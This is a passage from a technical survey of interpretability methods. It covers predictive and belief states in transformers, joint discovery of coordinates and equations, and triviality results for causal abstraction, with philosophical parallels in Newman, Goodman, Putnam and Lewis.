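Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, give the example of a source that produces 0 or 1 with equal probability after a 1 and always produces 1 after a 0, so it never produces two 0s in a row. There are 2, 3, 5 and 8 allowed sequences of lengths one to four. The ratio of each count to the one before approaches the golden mean, about 1.618, and *Inferring Pattern and Disorder in Close-Packed Structures from X-ray Diffraction Studies* explains that the process is named after this growth rate.

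Only the last symbol affects what comes next, so all pasts that end in 1 give the same probabilities for the future, and so do all pasts that end in 0. These probabilities differ between the two groups, so the process has two states, A (after a 1) and B (after a 0). From A, a 1 leads back to A and a 0 leads to B, each with probability ½. From B, the next symbol is always 1, which leads to A. If the process spends a share *p* of its time in A, then *p* = *p*/2 + (1 − *p*), so *p* is 2/3.

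The table compares these states with a coarser set and a finer set. For each set, it gives the average uncertainty about the next symbol and the memory needed to track the state, both in bits.

| States | Uncertainty about next symbol | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| One state for all pasts | 0.918 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.667 | 0.918 |
| A split by the symbol before last, and B | 0.667 | 1.585 |

With a single state, the best prediction is always that the next symbol is 1 with probability 2/3. This raises the uncertainty from 2/3 of a bit per symbol to 0.918, and a model built on it would produce the forbidden pair 00 one time in nine. (Barnett and Crutchfield print 0.918 for two states as well, but their formula gives 2/3.) Splitting A separates pasts that end in 01 from pasts that end in 11. Each is followed by 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the extra memory doesn't improve the predictions.

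### When the states are unique

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that this holds in general. No states computed from the past predict the future better than the predictive states. Another set of states that predicts equally well may divide a predictive state into several, but it can't combine pasts from different predictive states, because mixing two different distributions adds uncertainty, as in the table's first row. The predictive states therefore need the least memory of any set that predicts as well. Any rival that matches them in both prediction and memory is the same set with different labels, except possibly for pasts that have probability zero.

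In terms of the general joint search, the method first reduces the misfit as far as possible and then minimises the complexity of the features, which determine the regularities. The result is identifiable in the sense used for causal variables, but under different conditions. The researcher must know the exact probabilities of sequences of every length, whereas real data give only estimates. The process must be a single series of discrete symbols at discrete times, with statistics that do not change over time, and predictions may use only its own past. The theorem also concerns futures of all lengths, so someone who needs to predict only the next few symbols may be able to merge some states without making those predictions less accurate.

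### Belief states

Many processes have states that an observer can only infer. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a source that repeats a cycle of 0, 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle gives each step a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is a 1, it was either the fixed 1 (weight 1/3) or a random bit that came up 1 (weight 1/6). The next step is therefore the random bit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3.

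| Symbols seen | Next step is the fixed 0 | Next step is the fixed 1 | Next step is random | Probability that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Each row is a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states. The top and bottom rows give the same prediction for the next symbol, but they are different predictive states because after seeing 0, 1 the observer knows that the symbol after next is a 0.

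If η is the current belief and the matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of producing symbol *x* while moving from one hidden state to another, the new belief is

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries. With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained on such a process would hold an image of these points in its activations.

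### Looking for beliefs in a transformer

Shai and colleagues' main test used the Mess3 process, which has three hidden states and three tokens. Its belief states form a fractal inside the triangle because the same update rules repeatedly map the triangle into itself. They trained a transformer to predict the next token, computed the correct belief for every input, and used linear regression to predict that belief from the 64 numbers in the last layer's residual stream. The regression's predictions reproduced the fractal.

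A flexible enough fit might find any shape, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training, as the regression's error fell. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which keeps the fractal but breaks its link to the activations, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

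These controls show that the match isn't an artefact of the regression, but they don't show that the network tracks more than the next token's probabilities, which in Mess3 have much the same geometry as the beliefs. The two geometries are distinct in a second process, built from two random bits followed by a bit that records whether they differ. This process has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token predictions. Distances between points in the network's representation matched distances between beliefs closely (*R*² = 0.95) and distances between next-token predictions poorly (0.31). But the regression needed the activations of all layers together to recover this geometry, which no single layer contained.

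Shai and colleagues also cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand. It solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Good prediction therefore doesn't require a linear representation, and it is an empirical finding that training produced one. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the trained network computes new beliefs from old ones as the formula does.

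Later work examined that computation. The formula works through a sequence one symbol at a time, whereas attention combines information from all earlier positions in parallel. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes that attention therefore alters the ideal updates, and derives the geometry that should result. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) studies processes whose smallest generator uses the mathematics of quantum states in place of ordinary probabilities. The activations of a transformer and a recurrent network fitted beliefs about that generator's state better than beliefs based on a classical approximation with a memory of three symbols. Both networks are ordinary software, so the finding is about which description is compact, not about quantum physics in the machine.

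### Separate beliefs about separate agents

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) extended the approach to data from several independent sources. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) then extended it to sources that influence each other, such as two agents that each respond to the other's last action. They proved that if the beliefs about the two agents start out independent, they stay independent, because the observer sees every action. The observer can then store two small beliefs instead of a joint one. In one example, where each agent has three memory states and one agent has three possible actions, the joint belief needs 26 dimensions, while the separate beliefs need 10.

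The number of dimensions saved by keeping separate beliefs grows quickly with the number of agents. In a version of the game "telephone" with five agents, a joint belief would need 59,048 dimensions and the separate beliefs 40. Ehrlich and colleagues trained transformers on games with two to five agents. With three or more agents, the number of directions that accounted for 95% of the variance in the last layer differed by at most one from the number of dimensions needed for separate beliefs.

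They also intervened on a transformer trained on two agents, replacing the part of the activations that held the belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence. If the network uses this belief, its next prediction should match the one that Bayes' rule gives for the altered belief. The swap closed about 98% of the gap between no effect and that target. This is much better evidence that the network uses the beliefs than a regression would be, although interventions were less effective for some other processes.

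In a further experiment, they left one agent's actions out of the data. The ideal observer then needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8, because it could no longer track the two beliefs separately. The trained networks also needed more directions, 27 on average instead of 16. Predictive states depend on what is recorded about a process, so even with this definition, the researcher's choice of what to record affects how simple the rule looks.

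### What the experimenters knew in advance

In all the experiments on trained networks so far in this section, the researchers knew the process that had generated the data. They used it to compute the correct beliefs, then looked for those beliefs in the activations. This is a regularities-first search with a supervised probe. The definition gives both the states and their rule from the probabilities of sequences, but nobody used it to find unknown features in a network. Ehrlich and colleagues call discovering beliefs without knowing the true ones the "pivotal next step", and suggest sparse dictionaries as one way to attempt it.

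Nobody has a generating process for language to start from. Shai and colleagues expect the belief states for language to need more dimensions than the residual stream has. A language model would then have to compress them, and the theory doesn't yet predict how. The researchers also say that belief states and features need not correspond one to one, since one belief may involve several features.

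A more basic limit is that the uniqueness theorem applies to the process, not to the network predicting it. A network could predict the golden-mean process perfectly using the redundant three-state version, or it could keep no running state and use attention to look up the previous token each time. One could apply the definition to a network's predictions instead of the data, but then any two networks with the same outputs would receive the same states. This would miss, for example, the difference between the two networks that add three numbers in different orders.

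### Learning coordinates and equations together

*The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) describes a process's predictive states and transitions as its equations of motion. For quantities that vary continuously, researchers can look for literal equations. In 2016, Brunton, Proctor and Kutz proposed a method for this called SINDy. The researcher supplies a library of possible terms, such as *x*, *x*² and *xy*, and a regression selects the few that account for the measured rates of change. The researcher has to start with the right variables for this to work.

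In 2019 Champion and colleagues removed that requirement by adding an autoencoder. An encoder φ turns the measurements *x* into a few coordinates *z*, and a decoder ψ turns them back. If Θ(*z*) is the library and Ξ the coefficients of its terms, training minimises

$$\|x-\psi(z)\|^2+\lambda_1\|\dot x-\nabla\psi(z)\,\Theta(z)\Xi\|^2+\lambda_2\|\nabla\phi(x)\,\dot x-\Theta(z)\Xi\|^2+\lambda_3\|\Xi\|_1$$

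The first term measures reconstruction error, and the last favours equations with few terms. The middle two compare the equation's predictions with the observed rates of change, first in the original measurements and then in the new coordinates. If they were compared only in the new coordinates, the encoder could reduce the error by shrinking *z*. The search is fully joint because the coordinates and the equation are learned in the same training run.

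A small example shows how much the result depends on the data. Suppose a positive quantity *q* decays according to *q̇* = −*q*, but the instrument records *u* = *e*^*q*. In terms of *u*, the equation is *u̇* = −*u* ln *u*, which a library of polynomials can't express. An encoder that takes the logarithm recovers *q* and an equation with one term. But an encoder that returns *z* = *q*³ also gives an equation with one term, *ż* = −3*z*. If the true equation is *q̇* = 1 − *q* instead, the cube obeys *ż* = 3*z*^(2/3) − 3*z*, which is ruled out because the library has no term for the fractional power.

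AI-Newton, a system that Fang and colleagues presented in 2025, explicitly proposes concepts and laws. It starts with positions, times and the settings of simulated experiments, and tests whether a new concept makes its laws simpler or more general. From 46 noisy mechanics experiments, it recovered Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation, although nobody had given it the concepts of mass or force.

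Song and colleagues' model, which follows a language model's activations from token to token, resembles the equation-learning autoencoder with its library restricted to linear terms. Following activations from layer to layer this way would be harder. In a physical system, the same equation holds at every moment, but each layer of a transformer usually has its own weights, so there may be no common equation to find. Recurrent networks suit this approach better because they apply the same weights at every step.

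### A dispute over rediscovered laws

When such a search finds a familiar law, it matters how much of that law the researchers had built in. In 2009 Schmidt and Lipson reported in *Science* that a program had found laws of mechanics in motion-tracking data "without any prior knowledge about physics". The program combined and altered formulas, keeping those that scored well as conserved quantities. It couldn't score them on constancy alone, because a trivial formula such as the number 7 is also constant. Instead, it compared how fast pairs of variables changed relative to each other in the data with the relative rates each formula implied.

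Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, examined the published score for systems with more than two variables. It compares the measured ratio *dx*/*dy* with

$$\frac{\dfrac{\partial f}{\partial y}+\dfrac{\partial f}{\partial x}\dfrac{dx}{dy}}{\dfrac{\partial f}{\partial x}+\dfrac{\partial f}{\partial y}\dfrac{dy}{dx}}$$

The numerator is the denominator times *dx*/*dy*, so the fraction equals *dx*/*dy* whatever *f* is. Every formula gets a perfect score, so the search could not have found anything with this score.

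Hillar and Sommer therefore tried to reconstruct the score that the program had really used. For a position *x* and its velocity *v*, their version rewards formulas that satisfy

$$\dot v\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial v}\pm v\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}=0$$

For a unit mass on a spring with *v̇* = −*x*, the plus sign in the score selects ½*v*² + ½*x*², which is the energy, or Hamiltonian. The minus sign selects ½*v*² − ½*x*², the Lagrangian, which yields the same motion but isn't conserved. The data are identical, so the sign determines which law is found. Hillar and Sommer trace the plus version to Hamilton's equations and the minus version to Newton's second law, and conclude that the claim to have used no physics "appears to be false".

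Their criticism is stronger for some systems than for others. With a single position and velocity, the plus version requires only that *f* stay constant, which presupposes very little about mechanics. Any function of the energy also passes, so the program favours the familiar formula because it is short. With several positions, the condition requires each position and its own velocity to balance separately. Hamilton's equations guarantee that the energy does this in suitable coordinates, but other conserved quantities, such as angular momentum, generally don't.

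The reconstruction also explains why Schmidt and Lipson's program found the Hamiltonian of a double pendulum but not its Lagrangian, since a search using the reconstructed score can't find that Lagrangian. However, Hillar and Sommer inferred the score from the publication, and *Science* rejected their comment.

Other researchers have stated such assumptions openly. In 2022 Lemos and colleagues built Newton's second and third laws into a neural network and used it to recover his law of gravitation from thirty years of solar-system data. In 2025 Vafa and colleagues built in neither law when they trained transformers and other general-purpose models on simulated orbits. The models predicted the orbits accurately, but the force law that the researchers extracted from a transformer's predictions made no physical sense.

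## Why a search without restrictions can always succeed

Most of the methods so far limit what can count as a feature, for example to directions in activation space or to rank-one pieces of a weight matrix. Without such a limit, some choice of features makes almost any regularity true. Suppose a network has 81 possible inputs and its activations at some layer differ for each one. Every property of the inputs is then also a function of the activations. There are 2⁸¹ ways to assign "yes" or "no" to the inputs, about 2.4 × 10²⁴, and each is available as a feature, so there is always a feature with the pattern of answers that a regularity requires.

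A regularity that holds for this reason is trivial, because it would also hold for any other network that represents different inputs differently. Philosophers found several versions of this problem long before anyone applied it to neural networks.

### Structure, colours and rocks

In the 1920s Bertrand Russell held that science gives us knowledge only of the physical world's structure, meaning the pattern of relations among things and not what those relations are. Max Newman objected in 1928 that this is almost no knowledge, and his objection is also a problem for the Ramsey–Lewis method. For example, a theory might claim only that some relation arranges four objects in a line. Any four objects can be numbered in any order, and a relation can be defined that holds between 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. If any set of pairs counts as a relation, the claim is therefore true of any four objects.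 The same is true of more complicated structures if there are enough objects. We therefore learn little from a claim about structure alone beyond how many things there are.

Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) defines a thing as "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain time *t*, or if it is blue and nobody does. Before *t*, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But "all emeralds are green" predicts that emeralds first examined after *t* will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" predicts that they will be blue. The mention of a time in its definition is not enough reason to reject "grue", because "green" also needs a time if we define it using "grue" and its reverse, "bleen" (blue if examined before *t*, green otherwise). A green thing is then one that is grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise. Goodman's solution was to favour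 the predicates that people have used more often in past predictions.

Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton without inputs or outputs. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B for seven minutes, starting and ending in A. The rock is in a different detailed physical state each minute, *s*₁ to *s*₇, because its surroundings keep affecting it. If we define A as "*s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇" and B as "*s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆", the rock goes through the same sequence as the automaton. For automata with inputs and outputs, Putnam concluded that a system implements every automaton that shares its outward behaviour.

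David Chalmers replied in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996) that an implementation must also behave correctly in states it never enters. If the automaton moves from B to A, any state of the rock that counts as B must lead to one that counts as A, whether or not the rock ever enters it. Putnam's definitions don't cover those unvisited states. Chalmers found this requirement too weak on its own, because a rock with a clock and a dial attached could meet it. He therefore required the automaton's state to have several components, each realised in its own part of the physical system. Ten yes-or-no components give 1,024 states, and the parts must interact correctly from every one.

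Interchange interventions test this sort of counterfactual, and a causal model has separate variables in place of Chalmers's components. Causal abstraction can still be trivial, however, because an alignment map can recombine the network's parts before the test begins.

### A circuit with an unused part

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) illustrate this with a small circuit in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The task is again hierarchical equality. The usual algorithm has one variable for each pair. Let *P* be +1 if the first pair matches and −1 if it doesn't, and let *Q* be the same for the second pair. The answer is the product *PQ*, which is +1 if both pairs match or neither does.

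The circuit works differently. One part, *D*, records whether the first pair matches, but nothing else uses it. Another part, *E*, computes the answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies *E*. No part of the circuit records whether the second pair matches. Yet we can define the algorithm's variables from the circuit's parts, and translate back, with

$$P=D,\quad Q=DE\qquad\text{and}\qquad D=P,\quad E=PQ$$

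If both pairs match, *D*, *E*, *P* and *Q* are all +1. When we swap in *P* = −1 from another input, the algorithm's answer changes to −1. Translating back gives *D* = *E* = −1, so the circuit's output also changes to −1. All the other swaps also give the predicted result, so IIA is 100%.

Overwriting *D* alone would have had no effect on the output. The swap works because the map also sets *E* to whatever value the algorithm requires. The map therefore performs part of the computation that the test attributes to the circuit.

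### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that something similar is possible for almost any network and any algorithm. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- One can list the possible inputs, as with texts or digital images, even if the list never ends.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- From every layer, the rest of the network can reach every output. For each output, some setting of the activations makes it the clear winner.
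- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answer on every input.

Under these assumptions, each layer has an invertible alignment map that makes every interchange intervention produce the output the algorithm predicts. The map leaves the network's inputs and outputs unchanged and reinterprets only the variables between them.

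The proof is easiest to follow for the two-variable algorithm above and the earlier version of the task, in which each of the four objects is one of three shapes. We number the 81 inputs and choose the map so that, at some layer, it turns the activations for input 12 into the three coordinates (12, 12, 12), and those for every other input into three copies of that input's number. We assign the first coordinate to *P* and the second to *Q*, and keep the third as a spare. Each coordinate alone identifies the input, so we can look up the correct value of *P* from the first and of *Q* from the second.

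Suppose that only the first pair matches in input 12, and that neither pair matches in input 40. We run the network on input 12 and swap in *P* from input 40:

$$h_{12}\;\xrightarrow{\ \text{map}\ }\;(12,12,12)\;\xrightarrow{\ \text{swap}\ }\;(40,12,12)\;\xrightarrow{\ \text{inverse map}\ }\;h^{*}$$

In a normal run all three numbers agree, so no normal run produces (40, 12, 12), and we are free to decide which activations *h** it stands for. Neither pair now matches, so according to the algorithm the answer should be "true". We therefore pick activations that no input produces and that make the rest of the network output "true".

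There are 81³ = 531,441 combinations of three numbers, and 81 of them occur in normal runs. The other 531,360 each need their own activations. We can't run out of activations, because a small enough change to them doesn't change the output, so every output has a region of activations that lead to it. Such a region contains more points than any list, even an infinite one, which is why the theorem also covers inputs of unlimited length. The spare coordinate records the original input for variables in later layers.

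The proof would work equally well for another algorithm for the same task, with different choices of *h**. The network only has to give different inputs different activations and have some activations that produce each answer. The map supplies the rest of the algorithm's structure. The conclusion resembles Newman's and Putnam's. Once the network has the right outward behaviour and enough neurons, the claim that it implements a particular algorithm adds no information about it.

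The assumptions are mild but do not hold for every network. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random real-valued weights gives different inputs different activations with probability one. They also found no two inputs with the same activations among 1,280,000 inputs to their trained equality network. But some language models may be unable to produce every token, which would violate the third assumption.

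### Aligning networks that can't do the task

Proving that the map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it by training, so Sutter and colleagues repeated the distributed alignment search on the hierarchical equality task with three kinds of map. The first left the neurons as they were, the second rotated activation space, and the third was an invertible neural network with up to ten layers.

The trained network had three layers of 16 neurons. With rotations, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that this layer no longer holds the intermediate comparisons in a usable form. With the nonlinear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. So the conclusion about where the network holds a variable depended on the kind of map. Even on networks with random weights, the most complex maps reached more than 80% on new samples, where guessing would give about 50%.

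For the algorithm that stores the first object, accuracy again stayed near 50% with every kind of map. By the theorem, a perfect map exists, so Sutter and colleagues investigated why training hadn't found it. With only 1,000 training examples, the nonlinear map reached more than 99% accuracy on them. With 1,280,000, it reached no more than 55%, even on its training data. The network kept all its inputs distinct, but those with the same results on the two comparisons ended up extremely close together. The map probably lacked the capacity to separate so many of them. Ordinary training therefore can't always find a perfect map.

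The other main experiment used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to continue text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the first or the second name appears again. Only the two larger models learned the task, but with random weights, models of all four sizes reached an IIA of 100%. After training, the two smaller models also aligned with the algorithm despite being unable to do the task, though less accurately than with random weights.

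Sutter and colleagues then followed the 410-million-parameter model through its training, where it began to solve the task at about step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave almost perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA as training went on, and rotations came close only for the fully trained model. The accuracy of a powerful map therefore gives almost no information about this network, but the complexity of the simplest map that works does change as the network learns.

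Sutter and colleagues ran their most direct test on networks with a known algorithm. The task involves three comparisons, *a*, *b* and *c*, each between a pair of objects. The correct answer is "(*a* and *b*) or (*b* and *c*)", which can also be computed as "*b* and (*a* or *c*)". They trained some networks to hold the intermediate values of the first formula in their second layer, and others to hold those of the second formula there. The table gives the IIA in that layer.

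| Formula the network learned | Formula tested | Rotation | Nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (*a* and *b*) or (*b* and *c*) | the same | perfect | almost perfect |
| (*a* and *b*) or (*b* and *c*) | the other | about 0.75 | almost perfect |
| *b* and (*a* or *c*) | the same | perfect | perfect |
| *b* and (*a* or *c*) | the other | about 0.65 | perfect |

Rotations identify the right formula in both cases, while nonlinear maps fit both formulas about equally well. For a joint search, equally good fits are worse than a low score, because they would give no basis for choosing the regularities that the network follows over others.

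### Linear maps and complexity

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps. The proof no longer works under this restriction because a rotation can't send each of half a million combinations to a separately chosen place. A rotation also can't reproduce the trick with *D* and *E*, which relies on multiplying them.

However, a linear search can miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues cite several examples, including small recurrent networks that memorise sequences. It is less clear how much this matters for language models. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents nonlinearly, although some variables need several dimensions.

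Linear maps can also succeed when they shouldn't. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which a linear map combines causally unrelated features into an imitation of the proposed variable, and finds such "parasites" in experiments. More flexible maps make them more likely. In one task, such a map let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. A parasite doesn't prove that the real variable is absent, since the network may represent it in a form the map can't extract. The paper therefore recommends trying more expressive maps, together with harder tasks, when simple methods fail.

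A search could penalise complicated maps rather than forbid them, as the general formula for joint search does with its penalty on features. The map in the proof would incur a large penalty if it had to store 531,360 separate assignments, compared with the 120 adjustable angles in a rotation of 16 neurons. But the map could instead compute the input from the activations and run the algorithm itself, which may take far less space.

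The small circuit shows how much depends on the price. A literal description takes four comparisons, one for *D* and three for *E*. The two-variable algorithm takes three, plus one in the map, because multiplying two ±1 values amounts to checking whether they are equal. Both descriptions have a misfit of zero. If each comparison costs λ_R in the regularities and λ_F in the map, the totals are

$$4\lambda_R\qquad\text{and}\qquad 3\lambda_R+\lambda_F$$

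The search selects the literal description only if λ_F is greater than λ_R. If the search can leave out *D*, which affects nothing, the literal description has a total penalty of 3λ_R and is selected for any positive weights. So the result depends on the weights and on what an explanation must include, and the circuit doesn't determine either.

Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to set the balance. They compare the problem to an older debate about probes, in which researchers worried that a complex probe might learn a concept by itself instead of finding it in the activations. Some measured how much a probe could memorise, and others measured its description length, but they never agreed on one solution.

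### Which interventions and inputs should count

Researchers could also restrict interventions to one existing part of a system at a time. This would rule out the false account of the circuit, because they would find that *D* has no effect. But it would also rule out the correct account of the network that rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees, because changing one variable there means changing both neurons.

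*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes a related distinction. Two models can agree exactly under corresponding interventions even when nothing indicates where the detailed model represents each variable of the simpler one. Locating the variables requires a stricter relation, which assigns each variable its own block of the detailed model, with no overlap. This helps only if the choice of blocks is also restricted. Otherwise, a map can create new coordinates and give each variable its own, as the map in the theorem does.

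The test could also require more interventions. The theorem covers only values that arise from actual inputs, and its proof relies on these values being listable. The proof would no longer apply if the map also had to predict the effect of every other value a variable could take. But then the test would depend partly on how the network behaves in states it never enters, and a failure there might not matter for its normal computation.

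Testing on new inputs looks more promising, because the map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting. In the main experiment with Pythia, the training and test sentences were different but used the same names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, the test distinguished a network that had learned the task from one that hadn't. Even the complex maps failed on the 410-million-parameter model with random weights, while on the trained model the nonlinear map was still perfect and the rotation did reasonably well.

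This experiment tested only one algorithm, so it doesn't show that new inputs would expose a wrong algorithm in a trained network. New samples of the same kind aren't enough, because the nonlinear maps fitted both formulas with *a*, *b* and *c* even on samples that weren't used to train them. Goodman's problem also remains. Many maps agree on every tested input but differ on the rest, just as "green" and "grue" do. A successful test on new names supports a prediction about further names only if we have some reason to expect one continuation rather than another.

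### Natural properties and the package deal

In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), David Lewis argued that some properties are objectively more natural than others. He accepted that every set of things, however mixed, corresponds to a property, but he held that only a small minority of properties are perfectly natural. These account for real similarities between things, and finding them is the task of physics. On this view, "green" is far from perfectly natural, but it is more natural than "grue".

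Lewis needed natural properties for his account of laws. He took laws to be the regularities in whichever true system best balances simplicity and strength. But a system's simplicity depends on its vocabulary. For any complicated theory *T*, we can define a predicate *F* that applies to exactly the things in worlds where *T* is true. The short sentence "everything is *F*" then implies all of *T*. To exclude such systems, Lewis allowed only those whose basic terms refer to perfectly natural properties.

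In a neural network, the closest thing to natural features might be the quantities that the network's own parts respond to. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so directions are more plausibly natural than arbitrary functions. This is a reason, apart from convenience, to prefer linear maps, but it doesn't produce a complete list of natural features. In the networks that learned modular addition, researchers needed the phases of whole families of neurons, and they discovered this only while revising the regularities.

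Barry Loewer objected that, on Lewis's account, science might find the simplest and strongest theory and still miss the laws because the theory's terms did not match the natural properties, and nobody could ever tell. In "Laws and Natural Properties" (2007), he proposed a "package deal" that compares whole packages of properties and laws by the standards scientists would apply to a final theory of physics. The natural properties are whichever ones appear in the best package, so they don't have to be fixed beforehand.

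This is joint identification applied to the whole world. It also shows why choosing features and regularities together isn't circular in itself, since the package as a whole can still do badly. But the standards for judging the package have to come from outside it. "Everything is *F*" would win if brevity were the only standard, even though nobody can use it to predict anything without already knowing what *T* implies. Interpretability researchers have much less experience than physicists of what makes a theory good, and in a formal search they have to build their standards into the terms of the search objective and the choice of tests.

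### Implementing an algorithm and explaining behaviour

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of it after some permissible translation. If every translation is permissible, then every network that meets the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. They don't regard this as absurd, because researchers can use the translation to control the network in terms of the algorithm's variables, changing one without changing the others. If the only aim is to explain one precisely defined behaviour of one network at one time, they find it hard to see what more anyone could ask for.

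Geiger and colleagues argue, however, that a claim of this kind can be true without being a good explanation. People usually want to know what a system will do on inputs they haven't tried, or after further training. Suppose a child correctly judges pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child really compares the two pairs and then compares the results, we would expect the child to succeed with pairs of arrows too, after learning to tell "up" from "down". An arbitrary map that fits only the shapes and faces gives us no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues also cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025), in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, for example when prices appeared in a different currency.

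The same reasoning lets us say that a network has made a mistake. If a network wrongly treats one pair of objects as the same, we can always write a modified algorithm that includes this exception and fits perfectly. If we search only for the best fit, we will always choose the modified algorithm and never find that the network has misrepresented anything. To call the case an error, we have to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly less well.

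In their reply, Geiger and colleagues concede that causal abstraction alone doesn't identify the algorithm that explains a network's behaviour, and that a variable's causal role isn't enough to determine what it represents. Researchers also need to know how the system learns and which forms of representation are natural for it. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks, but they don't say how to find them.

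They also make the theorem sound less practical than it is by reporting that Sutter and colleagues couldn't learn the necessary maps, even with multi-layered reversible networks. Training failed only for the algorithm that stores the first object. For the other algorithms, it found maps that worked, including some for networks with random weights.

### What a joint search has to hold fixed

A joint search has even more freedom than these tests, because it can change the algorithm as well as the map. The researcher has to fix which functions of the activations can be features, how heavily to penalize a complicated feature compared with a complicated rule, and which interventions an explanation must predict. Fixing the inputs and outputs alone isn't enough, because the theorem holds even when they are fixed. Some test inputs should also differ from the training inputs in a known way, as the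 new names did.

Researchers have to make these decisions before they see the results. Otherwise, if a linear search fails, they can add layers to the map until it succeeds, and the theorem all but guarantees that it eventually will. They can also check directly whether the restrictions are tight enough by running the same search where it should fail, such as on a network trained to use a different algorithm. In the test with the two formulas, the nonlinear maps fitted the wrong formula about as well as the right one, so their success with the right one was no evidence for it.

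## Several accounts that fit the same network

Restricting the alignment map and testing on new inputs can rule out the arbitrary translations behind the triviality theorem. But several sensible explanations may still pass every test, for instance because a network stores the same quantity in two places. The most direct way to measure how often this happens is to test every explanation of a restricted kind, which is possible only for very small networks.

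### Every explanation of an XOR network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for networks that compute logical functions. Their main example is XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. An explanation may use only logic gates, such as AND and OR, and must specify which neurons hold each gate's value.

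They searched in both orders. Starting from the network, they listed the circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own, then the ways to label each circuit's neurons as gates consistent with the activations. Starting from the algorithm, they took two formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate values with an IIA of 100%.

| Question | Perfect answers |
|---|---|
| Which circuit computes XOR? | 85 |
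| Which gates do a circuit's neurons compute? | 536 per circuit on average, 45,543 in all |
| Which formula does the network use? | both of the two tested |
| Which neurons hold the formula's variables? | 159 placements for the two formulas together |

Several labels can fit the same neuron because an activation can take many values and a gate's output only two, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off. In a second XOR network, one neuron acts as a NAND gate (false only if both inputs are true) with a cut-off of −0.003, and as a NOR gate (true only if both are false) with a cut-off of 0.321. One circuit that contains this neuron has 24 valid labellings. In 12 of them, this neuron is the NAND gate and its neighbour is the NOR gate, and the other 12 swap these two labels.

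Some labellings differ only for combinations of neuron values that never occur in normal runs. A later neuron in the same circuit could compute "NAND or NOR", or it could copy the NAND. These give different results only if the NOR is true and the NAND is false, which no pair of inputs can produce. A researcher could produce that combination by overwriting the two neurons, but the search for labels used only normal runs.

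### Two placements with perfect scores

In the second network, Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 XOR formulas up to a certain depth, and four fitted. One of the four computes XOR as "at least one input is true, and not both". One neuron in the first layer holds "not both", and either of the other two neurons can hold "at least one".

A hand-built network shows how both placements can have perfect IIA. Its hidden units *p* and *q* are each 1 if at least one input is true, and *r* counts the true inputs. The output is true if *p* + *q* − *r* is at least 1.

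| True inputs | *p* | *q* | *r* | *p* + *q* − *r* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | true |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | false |

Suppose *p* holds "at least one" and *r* holds "not both". We run the network with no true inputs and swap in *p* from a run with one true input. The sum becomes 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the output changes to true, which matches the formula. The reverse swap gives 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the output is false, which also matches. So do the results of all other swaps of *p* alone or *r* alone. Since *q* behaves exactly like *p*, the placement that uses *q* and *r* does equally well.

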